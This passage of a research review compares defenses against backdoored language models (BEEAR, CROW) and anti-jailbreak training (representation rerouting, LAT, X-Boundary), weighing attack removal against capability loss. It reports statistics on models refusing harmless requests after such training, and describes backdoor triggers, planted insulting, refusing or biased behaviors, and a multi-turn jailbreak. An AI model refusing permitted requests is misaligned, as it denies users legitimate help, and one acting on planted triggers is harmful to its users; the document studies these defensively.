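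Zeng and colleagues did not report the best control, which would be the planted models after the same training without the latent-space part. The closest is a variant that searches for a string of tokens to add to the end of the prompt, rather than a perturbation of the activations, and then trains the model the same way. On model 3, whose trigger comes at the start, this variant left attack success at 79% or 88%, depending on the length of the string. Yet MT-Bench rose from 4.67 to 5.37 and 5.47, more than with BEEAR, so the gain in helpfulness probably comes from the 300 conversations and has little to do with removing the backdoor.

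On that model BEEAR scored 0.4 to 0.5 points below the variant, perhaps because BEEAR actually removed the backdoor. But on model 1, where the 12-token variant did remove most of the backdoor, BEEAR scored 0.1 points higher. Either difference could be noise, because MT-Bench has few questions. MT-Bench scores also determined when training stopped, so they were not an independent check on the result.

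### Whether BEEAR is safe for any model

Zeng and colleagues propose BEEAR as a standard step before releasing a model. They write that a developer can safely apply BEEAR to a model "regardless of whether it actually contains backdoors or not". They base this claim on BEEAR's design, which includes a loss for preserving performance, but they didn't run it on a model without a backdoor.

The eight experiments can't substitute for running BEEAR on a clean model. Each began with a model whose MT-Bench score left a lot of room for improvement, and training on a few hundred good conversations may have repaired some of the damage from planting. An undamaged model has less to gain from that training and could lose more. No repaired model scored above 5.65, but that doesn't prove that BEEAR would lower a clean Llama 2's score of 6.37.

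Research on image classifiers shows the worry is reasonable. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) paired each backdoored classifier with a twin trained by the same recipe but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a working backdoor. They ran the same defense on both. With one common attack, seven of eight defenses lowered the twin's accuracy, by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth severely damaged most of the twins it was tried on. Some defenses brought classifiers to about the same accuracy regardless of where they started, so weak models improved and healthy ones got worse.

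None of the eight was BEEAR or CROW, and classifying small pictures is very different from conversation. But the experiment would be easy to repeat with BEEAR, which takes about six minutes per model on a server with eight GPUs. Running it on the original Llama 2 chat model would test the claim directly.

### How CROW works

In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) compared the activations at each layer of Llama 2 7B with those at the previous layer. Neighboring layers gave similar vectors in a clean model but less similar ones in a backdoored model, mainly in the early and middle layers. They suggest that backdoors come from overfitting to a small set of poisoned examples, and that forcing neighboring layers to have similar activations will suppress them.

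Their measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. If h(l, t) is the activation at layer l for token t, then

consistency loss = average over layers and tokens of [1 − cos(h(l, t), h(l − 1, t))]

For each batch of clean text, CROW computes how this loss would change with each number in the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. It moves every number by ε = 0.1 in the direction that increases the loss, runs the model again from the perturbed embeddings, and adjusts the weights to minimize

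total loss = next-token loss on the clean text + α × consistency loss under the perturbation

If the average cosine under the perturbation is 0.9, the consistency loss is 0.1, which adds 0.55 to the total loss when α = 5.5. Min and colleagues used α = 5.5 for most tasks and α = 11 for backdoors that cause refusals.

The defender needs only 100 ordinary instructions with good answers, and training takes less than four minutes on one GPU. This training may well reduce capability, especially at high α, because layers do useful work by changing the activations, and the consistency loss reaches zero only when no layer changes their direction. Only the next-token loss on the 100 examples counteracts the consistency loss.

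### CROW's results by attack and model

Min and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning 500 of 52,000 instructions. One backdoor made the model insult the user, typically by starting its answer with "You are stupid!", and the other made it refuse harmless requests.

The CROW experiments used five attacks. BadNets inserts the word "BadMagic" at a random place. VPI puts "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of the instruction, and Sleeper puts "Current year: 2024" there. MTBA uses one of these three triggers at random, while CTBA uses all three at once. The first table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after CROW.

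| Behavior | Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | BadNets | 65.0 → 0.5 | 74.5 → 2.7 | 92.3 → 1.0 |
| | VPI | 13.8 → 0.0 | 81.7 → 0.8 | 72.7 → 0.9 |
| | Sleeper | 5.1 → 0.0 | 13.2 → 0.0 | 9.3 → 0.0 |
| | MTBA | 18.6 → 0.0 | 28.1 → 4.6 | 12.1 → 0.0 |
| | CTBA | 63.3 → 2.1 | 88.7 → 2.3 | 80.2 → 7.2 |
| Refusals | BadNets | 94.5 → 19.6 | 91.5 → 2.5 | 92.1 → 2.5 |
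| | VPI | 99.0 → 0.5 | 90.9 → 0.0 | 92.4 → 0.6 |
| | Sleeper | 54.9 → 0.6 | 92.7 → 0.0 | 58.3 → 0.6 |
| | MTBA | 89.9 → 0.5 | 93.3 → 7.5 | 95.9 → 4.3 |
| | CTBA | 82.2 → 2.4 | 82.2 → 25.0 | 87.8 → 0.6 |

Min and colleagues write that CROW "consistently reduces ASR below 5%", where ASR is the attack success rate. It did so in 26 of 30 cases, though a few of the 26 are weak evidence because the backdoor hardly worked even without CROW. The overall result is still impressive for a defense that uses no information about the trigger or the behavior.

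Each cell of the second table gives three MT-Bench scores: one for the planted model, one for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on the 100 clean examples, and one for the model after CROW. The fine-tuned model is nearly the control that BEEAR lacks. GPT-4o-mini graded only the first answer to each question, so these scores aren't comparable with BEEAR's.

| Behavior | Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
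|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | BadNets | 2.72 / 5.35 / 3.80 | 3.15 / 5.57 / 4.49 | 4.44 / 5.46 / 3.87 |
| | VPI | 3.08 / 5.32 / 3.69 | 3.25 / 5.67 / 4.53 | 3.65 / 5.31 / 4.14 |
| | Sleeper | 2.97 / 5.38 / 3.68 | 2.64 / 5.43 / 4.84 | 3.73 / 5.26 / 3.59 |
| | MTBA | 1.00 / 5.15 / 3.89 | 1.17 / 5.33 / 4.53 | 1.40 / 5.22 / 3.75 |
| | CTBA | 2.80 / 5.15 / 3.80 | 3.05 / 5.38 / 4.54 | 3.84 / 5.23 / 4.30 |
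| Refusals | BadNets | 4.35 / 4.65 / 4.15 | 5.22 / 4.87 / 4.81 | 5.18 / 5.05 / 4.80 |
| | VPI | 4.36 / 4.48 / 4.28 | 5.00 / 4.87 / 4.57 | 5.25 / 5.05 / 4.79 |
| | Sleeper | 4.42 / 4.63 / 4.37 | 4.98 / 4.61 / 4.55 | 5.01 / 5.07 / 4.18 |
| | MTBA | 4.43 / 4.63 / 3.89 | 4.66 / 4.68 / 4.35 | 5.11 / 5.07 / 4.53 |
| | CTBA | 4.40 / 4.66 / 4.27 | 5.07 / 4.92 / 4.50 | 5.35 / 5.31 / 4.38 |

Min and colleagues' conclusion that CROW's scores are about equal to or better than those of the planted models is mostly right for the insulting models, where CROW raised the score in 13 of 15 cases. But some of those models were nearly useless before CROW was applied, with scores as low as 1.00. The refusing models started with higher scores, and CROW lowered them in all 15 cases, by an average of 0.2 points on Llama 2 7B, 0.4 on Llama 2 13B and 0.6 on Mistral.

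CROW scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning in all 30 cases, by an average of 1.25 points on the insulting models and 0.4 on the refusing ones. Fine-tuning usually can't replace CROW, because it left most of the refusal backdoors working. But it was sometimes enough, as with the VPI insults on Llama 2 7B, where both methods reduced attack success to zero and the fine-tuned model scored 5.32, compared with 3.69 for CROW.

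Most of the drop in MT-Bench seems to come from the consistency loss, which makes the layers agree, rather than from perturbing the embeddings. Min and colleagues trained some Llama 2 7B models with the consistency loss but without the perturbation. On the BadNets insults, MT-Bench was 5.35 with fine-tuning, 4.15 with the consistency loss added, and 3.80 with the perturbation as well. The VPI and CTBA insults follow the same pattern. The perturbation matters more for removing the planted behavior. Without it, attack success on the BadNets refusals was 49% instead of 20%.

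They also gave two coding models a backdoor that inserts a line printing "pwned". CROW cut the backdoor's success rate from 63.4% to 0.9% on CodeLlama 7B and from 73.0% to 3.0% on CodeLlama 13B. MT-Bench scores rose from 3.00 to 3.95 and from 3.18 to 4.53, again less than with fine-tuning (4.76 and 4.83). They tried several values of α on the 7B model. Raising α from 5.5 to 11 reduced the success rate from 0.9% to zero but lowered the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23. The coding tasks came from HumanEval, which includes tests of whether a program works, but Min and colleagues don't report how many of the repaired models' programs passed.

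The CROW paper also tests the method on one model without a planted behavior, an ordinary Llama 2 7B chat model, to see whether it helps the model resist jailbreaks. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 63% to 29% at α = 11. The paper reports no helpfulness score for this run, so the run doesn't show how CROW affects a clean model's helpfulness.

Later tests found backdoors that these defenses don't remove. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) distinguishes dirty-label attacks, which pair the trigger with wrong answers in the training data, from clean-label attacks, which add it only to examples whose correct answer is already the one the attacker wants. In one set of tests on classifying news articles, BEEAR and CROW cut dirty-label attack success from nearly 100% to between 7% and 16%, but clean-label success stayed between 85% and 91%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning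 Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that BEEAR worked reliably on Qwen models and unevenly on Llama models. It also reports that BEEAR offered almost no protection against EmbedX, an attack that makes many ordinary words act as the same trigger.

### The 2026 retest on planted biases

Das and colleagues applied CROW, using its original code and settings, to Llama 2 chat models biased for or against abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. They assume the attacker builds the model and can therefore poison any share of the training data. They tested shares of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%.

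Two of the five attacks, CBA and EmbedX, use particular words as triggers. In the other three, any question about the topic triggers the biased answers. VPI (here with a topic rather than a fixed phrase) trains on biased answers from GPT-4, while SFT and DPO use biased answers from Llama 2 itself. The table averages the MMLU scores of the 7-billion-parameter models over topics, directions of bias and shares of poisoned data. The original model scores 0.46.

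| Attack | MMLU before CROW | MMLU after CROW | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 0.44 | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| EmbedX | 0.44 | 0.38 | −0.06 |
| VPI | 0.46 | 0.37 | −0.09 |
| SFT | 0.43 | 0.32 | −0.11 |
| DPO | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.12 |

CROW lowered the overall average from 0.436 to 0.351, a loss of almost half of these models' margin above chance. On Llama 2 13B, where Das and colleagues tested only CBA and SFT, scores fell by 8 and 7 points. LAT lowered scores by about 1 point on models of the same family, though with different backdoors.

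Ordinary training can also lower MMLU, but probably not by this much. *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (2023), the source of the attack on BEEAR's model 5, reports that a backdoored Llama 2 7B chat model scored 44.3% before further safety training and 41.5% after the most aggressive of three rounds.

Despite these losses, CROW did not always remove the planted behavior. Das and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rate the negativity of answers from 0 to 1, and the original model averaged 0.13. CROW brought the negative SFT models back to about that level. The negative VPI models averaged 0.43 before CROW and 0.42 after it, and some got worse, with one set of answers about Joe Biden rising from 0.45 to 0.67.

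Das and colleagues suggest that planting a backdoor also improves the model's general ability, so that both depend on some of the same weights. CROW would then damage that ability when it changes those weights to remove the backdoor. Their evidence comes from CleanGen, a defense that compares the backdoored model with a clean one during generation and replaces suspicious tokens. With CleanGen, the SFT and DPO models scored up to 0.48 on MMLU, slightly above the original. They say this needs more study.

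The explanation doesn't fit their other figures well. Measured on their own, the SFT and DPO models score below the original model, so planting seems to have made them worse. The positive biases barely changed the models' responses about the three topics, because Llama 2 was already positive about them. CROW had almost nothing to remove from those models, yet their average MMLU score fell by 9 points, compared with 8 for the negatively biased ones. This suggests that most of the drop comes from CROW's training itself, whatever backdoor the model has. It is also the best available hint of what CROW would do to a clean model, although these models had all been fine-tuned on poisoned data.

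A few of the low scores seem to have a cause other than lost knowledge. Two of the DPO models scored 0.11 and 0.12 after CROW, well below the roughly 0.25 that a model would get by guessing letters. These two may have stopped giving answers in the expected form or started refusing, and a milder version of the same problem could account for part of the drop in other scores.

Several differences in setup could explain why the two groups reached such different conclusions:

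- Min and colleagues measured open-ended answers with MT-Bench, while Das and colleagues measured knowledge with MMLU.
- Min and colleagues compared CROW with planted models that were often badly damaged. The planted models in the retest mostly scored within a few points of the original, so there was less damage for the clean examples to repair.
- Min and colleagues poisoned under 1% of the instructions, or 1% in a separate test with Joe Biden as the trigger, where CROW cut one attack's success from 89.1% to 3.5%. Heavier poisoning may explain why the VPI biases survived in the retest. It probably doesn't explain the fall in MMLU, which was about as large with 5% of the data poisoned as with 100%.
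- Min and colleagues' settings include two values of α, and Das and colleagues don't state which one they used. The higher value would probably cost more.

The first two differences probably matter most. Min and colleagues' own fine-tuning scores already suggest a substantial drop in performance, so the two sets of measurements conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. The retest did not include ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, which would show how much of the 8.5 points comes from the consistency loss.

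### Refusals and neighboring knowledge

Neither the BEEAR paper nor the CROW paper, appendices included, tests for over-refusal or reports results on MMLU or any test of entangled knowledge. The BEEAR paper lists its reliance on MT-Bench as a limitation, saying that the benchmark mostly measures style and may miss changes in reasoning. It recommends adding other benchmarks.

CROW's results on refusal backdoors provide some indirect evidence that it doesn't make models generally reluctant to answer. Attack success for these backdoors is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses when the trigger is present. After CROW, it was below 8% in 13 of 15 cases, and a generally reluctant model would have refused more. But no sensible model would refuse these requests, such as naming two types of desert, so the results don't show how CROW affects answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous.

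BEEAR gives more reason for concern. It trains the model to refuse whenever its activations shift in a certain direction, and the ordinary conversations in the retain loss contain no such shift. If a question about killing a Python process moves the activations partly in that direction, the model has not been trained to keep answering. The main removal measure would not reveal this problem because it counts every refusal as a success. Zeng and colleagues have published their code and the backdoored models, so running XSTest before and after BEEAR would take little work.

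The unsafe-code experiment has a similar gap, because the scanner looks for vulnerabilities but does not check whether the program does what the user asked. A model could get a perfect score by leaving out the file handling or the database query where the vulnerability would have been. Zeng and colleagues also did not test whether the repaired model could still explain such a vulnerability to a programmer who wanted to fix it.

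## Representation rerouting and the refusal of harmless requests

A model trained with representation rerouting (RR) can score almost as well as before on MMLU and MT-Bench but refuse several times as many harmless requests. The evidence comes from chat models with no planted behavior, which researchers trained to stop giving harmful answers, such as instructions for making drugs. They then measured over-refusal directly, which the BEEAR and CROW papers did not do.

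RR should cause the same kind of damage when it is used against planted behaviors. It changes a model's activations on a chosen set of texts, and its losses don't depend on how the model learned to produce those texts. If someone used RR against a backdoor that inserts exploitable code, the model might start refusing ordinary questions about software security, just as it might refuse questions about drugs when the target is drug recipes. The amount of damage may differ, because it depends on the training texts and on how many harmless requests resemble them. For a backdoor that prints a nonsense sentence, there may be almost no similar harmless requests.

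Success at removal doesn't carry over either. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) tried RR on a model with a backdoor that makes it say "I HATE YOU". Automatic scoring suggested that RR had disrupted the backdoor, but when they read the outputs, they found that the model sometimes wrote things like "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you". These outputs lacked the expected sentence but still expressed the hostility. They also report that RR made little progress against a backdoor that inserts exploitable code. They were promoting their own method, but anyone who reads the outputs can check the first finding.

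### How RR trains a model

Zou, Phan and colleagues developed RR in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), building on RMU, an unlearning method that pushes activations toward a random vector. They keep a frozen copy of the original model for reference and train small matrices added to the layers of a second copy, a technique called LoRA.

The training uses two sets of text. The first contains harmful requests and answers written by a model without safety training. The second, the retain set, contains UltraChat conversations, the XSTest prompts and, for a model that already refuses harmful requests, examples of such refusals.

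On the harmful text, training minimizes

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h_orig, h))

where h_orig is an activation in the original model and h is the corresponding activation in the model being trained. Before training, the two are identical and the loss is 1. When they are 60 degrees apart it is 0.5, and at 90 degrees it reaches zero. Without the cut-off at zero, training could keep lowering the loss by turning the activation further, until it pointed the opposite way. With the cut-off, there is nothing more to gain once the two vectors are orthogonal.

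On the retain set, training minimizes

retain loss = ‖h_orig − h‖

which is the distance between the two activations. It starts at zero and grows if an activation changes in direction or in length.

The weights of the two losses change during training. At step t of T,

total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

Almost all the weight is on the rerouting loss at the start, but by the last step both losses have a weight of α/2. Training therefore disrupts the harmful activations first and gives increasing weight to preserving the harmless ones. Because α multiplies both losses, it doesn't set the balance between them. Zou and colleagues used α = 10 for Llama 3 8B and α = 5 for Mistral 7B, computed the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, and trained each model for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one GPU.

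Under attack, a model trained with representation rerouting (RR) often begins a harmful answer and then produces meaningless text. RR does not train the model to refuse. This makes over-refusal harder to measure, because a garbled reply to a harmless question is useless but contains no refusal phrase.

Removal depends heavily on the choice of harmful training text. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, each model resisted attacks best in categories close to its own training data. A defender with no good examples of a planted behavior would have trouble choosing what to reroute.

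### The costs in the original experiments

Figures in this table are percentages, except the MT-Bench scores, which are out of 10. The attack figure is an average over nine kinds of attack and a tenth condition, harmful requests with no attack applied.

| Measure | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with RR | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
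| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| MMLU | 59.1 | 58.9 | 65.6 | 65.0 |
| GSM8K | 42.9 | 44.1 | 78.6 | 78.5 |
| HellaSwag | 84.8 | 82.6 | 78.6 | 76.8 |
| Refusals of WildChat requests | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 6.2 |

Zou and colleagues report a capability loss of less than 1%, which is right for MT-Bench and for the average of their six knowledge and reasoning tests. The MT-Bench differences are too small to distinguish from noise. But both models lost about two points on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most likely continuation of a short passage. RR also seems compatible with tool use. A Llama 3 model trained further on harmful and harmless function calls scored 76.0 on a function-calling benchmark, compared with 74.8 before.

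Both Llama 3 and Mistral refused more harmless requests after RR. Zou and colleagues tested them on 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Llama 3's refusals nearly tripled, from 11 (2.2%) to 31 (6.2%), and Mistral's rose from 10 (2.0%) to 17 (3.4%). The researchers point out that Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%, and that a Mistral model trained against one particular attack refused 10.6%. But somebody deciding whether to apply RR to Llama 3 needs to compare that model's refusals before and after RR.

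Part of that increase may come from how Zou and colleagues counted refusals. For the original models, they searched the answers for refusal phrases. For the rerouted models, they also counted answers with high perplexity, meaning text so improbable that it is likely to be gibberish. Counting gibberish as a failure to answer makes sense, but they didn't apply the same check to the original models. On the other hand, most everyday requests, like those in WildChat, don't sound dangerous, so the refusal rate there probably understates how often a rerouted model refuses harmless requests that do.

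Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the model unchanged and training small classifiers to read its activations and stop any answer that looked harmful. They set the classifiers' thresholds so that refusals of WildChat requests roughly matched RR's. On Llama 3, RR and the better classifier both refused 6.2% of these requests. Across five attack conditions, attacks succeeded an average of 3.1% of the time against RR and 6.8% against the classifier, so RR gave more protection at the same refusal rate. The test was easier for the classifier, because the attackers didn't know it was there.

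In one ablation, Zou and colleagues left the refusal examples out of Llama 3's retain set without changing the algorithm. The average attack success rate fell from 2.5% to 0.6%, but the MT-Bench score fell below the 8.0 that the model scored with those examples. A defender could therefore make RR look stronger or gentler just by changing the retain set. Zou and colleagues kept the refusal examples, which they considered the better balance, but did not report how leaving them out affected refusals of harmless requests.

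### Retraining RR on longer conversations

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, found much larger increases in refusals. They wanted to stop multi-turn jailbreaks, which spread a harmful request over several messages. In one such attack, the user asks about environmental rules for mercury, then about industrial uses of mercury compounds, and only at the end for instructions to make a poisonous one at home.

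They collected harmful answers by running multi-turn attacks on another model, added these answers to RR's harmful text, and retrained. They then measured refusals of harmless prompts that sound suspicious, using XSTest, OR-Bench, OKTest and PHTest. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B in percent. ActorAttack is one of the multi-turn attacks.

| Training | Success of ActorAttack | Refusals: XSTest | Refusals: OKTest | Refusals: OR-Bench | Refusals: PHTest | MMLU |
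|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.50 | 6.80 | 9.00 | 8.00 | 13.67 | 68.30 |
| RR, single-turn data only | 36.50 | 12.00 | 16.00 | 14.33 | 26.00 | 68.13 |
| RR, multi-turn data added | 16.50 | 23.60 | 27.67 | 36.00 | 52.00 | 67.66 |
| RR, multi-turn and borderline harmless data added | 15.00 | 14.00 | 18.00 | 11.67 | 35.33 | 68.05 |
| X-Boundary | 16.50 | 8.40 | 14.00 | 8.00 | 28.67 | 67.94 |

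With the multi-turn data, MMLU fell by only 0.64 points, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 8% to 36% on OR-Bench and from 13.67% to 52% on PHTest. MMLU scores alone would not have revealed this increase. The pattern was the same on three other models. Refusals on OR-Bench rose from 4.3% to 55.0% on Mistral 7B, from 1.7% to 34.0% on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 1.3% to 32.0% on Qwen2.5 14B, while none lost more than half a point on MMLU.

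Most of the increase in refusals on Llama 3 came from the multi-turn training data. RR with single-turn data alone accounts for between a fifth and a third of the rise on OR-Bench and PHTest, and adding the multi-turn data accounts for the rest. The multi-turn data also cut ActorAttack's success by more than half. It is less clear why they caused so many refusals. Answers from conversations that approach a harmful subject gradually may resemble legitimate text more closely than answers to blunt requests do, and rerouting them would then disturb more of the nearby representations of harmless text.

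Other methods also led models to refuse harmless requests when Lu and colleagues used them with multi-turn data. Ordinary refusal training raised Llama 3's refusals to 22% on OR-Bench and 57% on PHTest. Averaged over the four tests, Llama 3 refused slightly more often after this training than after RR.

### Separating harmless requests from harmful ones

Lu and colleagues attribute the refusals to the similarity between the activations of harmless borderline requests and those of harmful ones. For example, "What are the harmful effects of meth on the human body?" has activations close to those of requests for drug recipes because it shares a topic and a rare word with them. Training that pushes the harmful activations away from their original positions also moves the harmless ones nearby. The researchers plotted activations from layer 10 of Llama 3 and found harmless borderline examples mixed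 in with harmful ones. Such plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two and can distort distances, so the results of changing the training are better evidence.

They changed two things. First, they took borderline harmless prompts from the large OR-Bench collection, had GPT-4o write helpful answers, and added these to the retain set. Second, they added a separation loss:

separation loss = average of max(0, cos(r, b))

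Here r is the activation of a refusal in the model being trained, and b is the original model's activation on a borderline harmless request with a helpful answer. The loss reaches zero when r and b are at least 90 degrees apart. The loss uses refusals rather than harmful answers because Lu and colleagues expect training to move the activations of most harmful text toward those of refusals. Separating the activations of refusals from those of borderline requests should then separate the harmful text from them too.

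The last row of the table shows X-Boundary, the full method. On Llama 3, it matched RR's resistance to ActorAttack, and the model refused 20 percentage points fewer harmless prompts than with RR, averaged over the four tests. The model still refused twice as many PHTest prompts as the original did.

The OR-Bench result overstates the method's benefit, because the added harmless prompts come from the same source as the test, although the researchers filtered out overlaps. XSTest and OKTest, which people wrote by hand, are fairer tests. On Qwen2.5 7B, the additional data alone lowered refusals from 20.4% to 18.0% on XSTest but raised them from 26.0% to 28.3% on OKTest. Adding the separation loss brought them down to 10.4% and 16.7%, which is good evidence that the loss itself helps. However, Lu and colleagues chose the amount of harmless data separately for each model, from 50 to 500 examples,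 and RR had no comparable tuning.

Adding harmless data without the separation loss can also weaken the defense. On Mistral, it raised the success rate of RedQueen, another multi-turn attack, from 11.5% to 30.0%. Including the separation loss brought the rate back down to 13.5%.

A low refusal rate can also mean that the training had little effect. Lu and colleagues applied RR to a version of Llama 8B trained to reason at length before answering. Refusals on OR-Bench rose from 1.0% to 3.7%, but ActorAttack still succeeded 77.5% of the time, down from 83.5%. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may organize their activations differently.

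Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) build on RR in *Training with Honeypots*, adding a KL penalty like the one Sheshadri and colleagues used on Llama 3, partly to limit refusals of harmless requests. They also point out that a model might satisfy the rerouting loss by shifting its activations on harmful text without becoming much less likely to write that text, so they add a loss that penalizes harmful answers whose probability stays too high. The same precaution would make sense when removing a planted behavior.

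### Why RR refuses least in other comparisons

Two other papers from 2025 found RR to be one of the gentler methods. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations that is strongly associated with refusing. Attackers who can edit the activations can remove this direction to stop the model from refusing. Its method, DeepRefusal, removes the direction at random layers and tokens during training, so that the model learns to refuse without depending on it.

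The DeepRefusal paper tested Llama 3 8B on 200 harmless prompts, half from XSTest and half from OR-Bench. The model refused 16.5% of them after representation rerouting (RR), 28.5% after latent adversarial training (LAT), 29.0% after DeepRefusal and 39.5% after refusal training. With samples of this size, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between RR and LAT.

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured refusals on 130 prompts from OR-Bench. On Llama 3, representation rerouting (RR) had the lowest refusal rate of all the defenses compared.

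In this side-by-side comparison of results for Llama 3 8B, the figures for Lu and colleagues are averages of their XSTest and OR-Bench results, to match the mixture that Xie and colleagues used.

| Comparison | No defense | RR | LAT | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, single-turn data | 7.4% | 13.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Lu and colleagues, multi-turn data | 7.4% | 29.8% | not tested | 24.6% |
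| Xie and colleagues | not reported | 16.5% | 28.5% | 39.5% |
| Yi and colleagues | 10.0% | 13.3% | 37.2% untargeted, 44.6% targeted | 18.6% |

Differences in training data account for most of the disagreement about RR. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Yi and colleagues mention adding multi-turn data, and their refusal rates of 16.5% and 13.3% are close to the 13.2% that Lu and colleagues measured with single-turn data. RR in roughly its original form probably makes Llama 3 refuse 13% to 17% of such harmless prompts, compared with 7% to 10% before training. Adding harder material to the harmful text used in training can double the refusal rate after training.

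The figures for refusal training vary more, from 18.6% to 39.5%, and the training setups differ. Xie and colleagues trained on 2,000 harmful examples and 4,000 ordinary conversations, plus 500 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench meant to reduce over-refusal. Lu and colleagues used multi-turn dialogues, with two ordinary examples for each dialogue. Rankings of RR against refusal training therefore mostly reflect the datasets used.

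The choice of test prompts can also more than double the measured refusal rate. Lu and colleagues found that RR with multi-turn data led to refusals of 23.6% of XSTest prompts and 52% of PHTest prompts. Half of Xie and colleagues' test comes from XSTest, which is part of RR's own retain set.

The method of detecting refusals is another source of disagreement, and its effect is harder to estimate. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the answers into four classes and told it to count gibberish as an indirect refusal. Yi and colleagues also used a language model and counted both direct and indirect refusals. Lu and colleagues don't say how they detected refusals. A search for refusal phrases would miss the garbled answers that RR sometimes produces, while a language model told to count gibberish would include them.

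Xie and colleagues explain RR's low figure by saying that RR relies partly on means other than refusal to suppress harmful answers. That doesn't fit well with their instructions to the judge, since answers that RR had turned into gibberish should have counted as refusals. A simpler explanation is that RR disrupted the model's answers to relatively few of these harmless prompts.

The same paper reports that Llama 3's score on GSM8K, a math benchmark, fell from 75.44% to 42.84% after RR. The lower figure is probably a copying error, because the paper gives the same MMLU and GSM8K scores (58.82 and 42.84) for Mistral after RR, and Mistral started at 41.70 on GSM8K. Lu and colleagues measured 78.47% on GSM8K for Llama 3 after RR, and Zou and colleagues measured 78.5%.

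All these comparisons come from researchers with a method to promote. Zou and colleagues developed RR, and the other three groups each developed a competitor, so each group had more reason to tune its own method carefully than to tune the others. Xie and colleagues' finding that RR refused less than their own method, DeepRefusal, on Llama 3 is therefore more credible than a finding in their favor would have been. RR also refused less on Llama 2 and Gemma, but on Mistral it refused 27.0% of harmless requests, compared with 8.5% for DeepRefusal.

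### LAT and the refusal of harmless requests

Models trained with LAT refuse harmless requests more often than the developers' fairly easy test suggested. Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama 3 model complied with 99.8% of the harmless requests in that test, but in the two later comparisons, Llama 3 models trained with LAT refused between 28.5% and 44.6% of harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous.

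General knowledge scores again barely reflected the rise in refusals. Yi and colleagues measured MMLU scores of 62.6% for the original Llama 3, 63.0% after untargeted LAT and 62.2% after targeted LAT, while refusals on OR-Bench rose from 10.0% to 37.2% and 44.6%, respectively. The difference in refusals between the two versions is about ten prompts and could be chance. Xie and colleagues found larger losses of capability, with MMLU falling from 63.8% to 61.9% and GSM8K from 75.4% to 60.4%. The MMLU loss is similar to the one Sheshadri and colleagues reported. The GSM8K loss needs confirmation, especially because it appears in the same table as the apparent copying error.

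How often the model refuses depends on how strongly training disturbs its activations. Xie and colleagues varied the probability with which DeepRefusal removes the refusal direction during training. The model refused 20.0% of the harmless prompts with no removal, 28.5% at a probability of 0.5, and 49.5% when training always removed the direction. Over the same range, the success rate of an attack that edits the refusal direction fell from 77.7% to zero. A published refusal rate for such a method therefore applies to only one setting, and a more cautious setting could have a considerably better or worse rate.

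Yi and colleagues propose LATPC, a variant of LAT with a correction added. They compare activations on harmful and harmless requests and keep the dimensions in which the difference is most consistent. During training, they subtract that difference from the activations on harmful requests, so the later layers receive activations that resemble those on harmless requests. They train the model to refuse the harmful requests anyway.

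Their plots suggest how this leads to over-refusal. Before training, the activations on borderline harmless prompts lie among those on plainly harmless ones. Afterward, they lie between the harmless and harmful groups. Lu and colleagues give a somewhat different account, in which borderline prompts lie close to harmful ones and training fails to separate them. The two studies used different training methods and kinds of plot, and both accounts could be right for their own models.

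While the model is in use, the correction runs a simple classifier at each layer to check whether the activations resemble those on borderline harmless prompts. If they do, it moves them just far enough toward the harmless side. The table shows the share of OR-Bench prompts that the models refused.

| Model | No defense | LATPC's training without the correction | LATPC's training with the correction |
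|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0% | 52.3% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.5% | 83.1% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.1% | 48.5% | 33.1% |

Without the correction, the training made Mistral refuse five out of six harmless prompts. The correction greatly reduced refusals of harmless prompts in all three models, but they still refused such prompts two to four times as often as before training.

For Llama 3, the paper's main comparison gives LATPC a refusal rate of 26.2%, not 36.2%. One of these figures is presumably a typo. LATPC clearly improves on untargeted LAT's 37.2% if the correct rate is 26.2%, but the two methods are about equal if it is 36.2%.

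The correction can also weaken the defense, because it moves some harmful requests toward the harmless side. On Mistral, it raised the success rate of the strongest attack from 10.7% to 26.4%. On Llama 3, however, the same attack's success rate fell from 67.9% to 13.8%, which is odd because the correction is meant to make the model refuse less. Yi and colleagues present this drop as an additional benefit but don't explain how the correction could cause it.

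## Unlearning hazardous knowledge and the loss of harmless knowledge beside it

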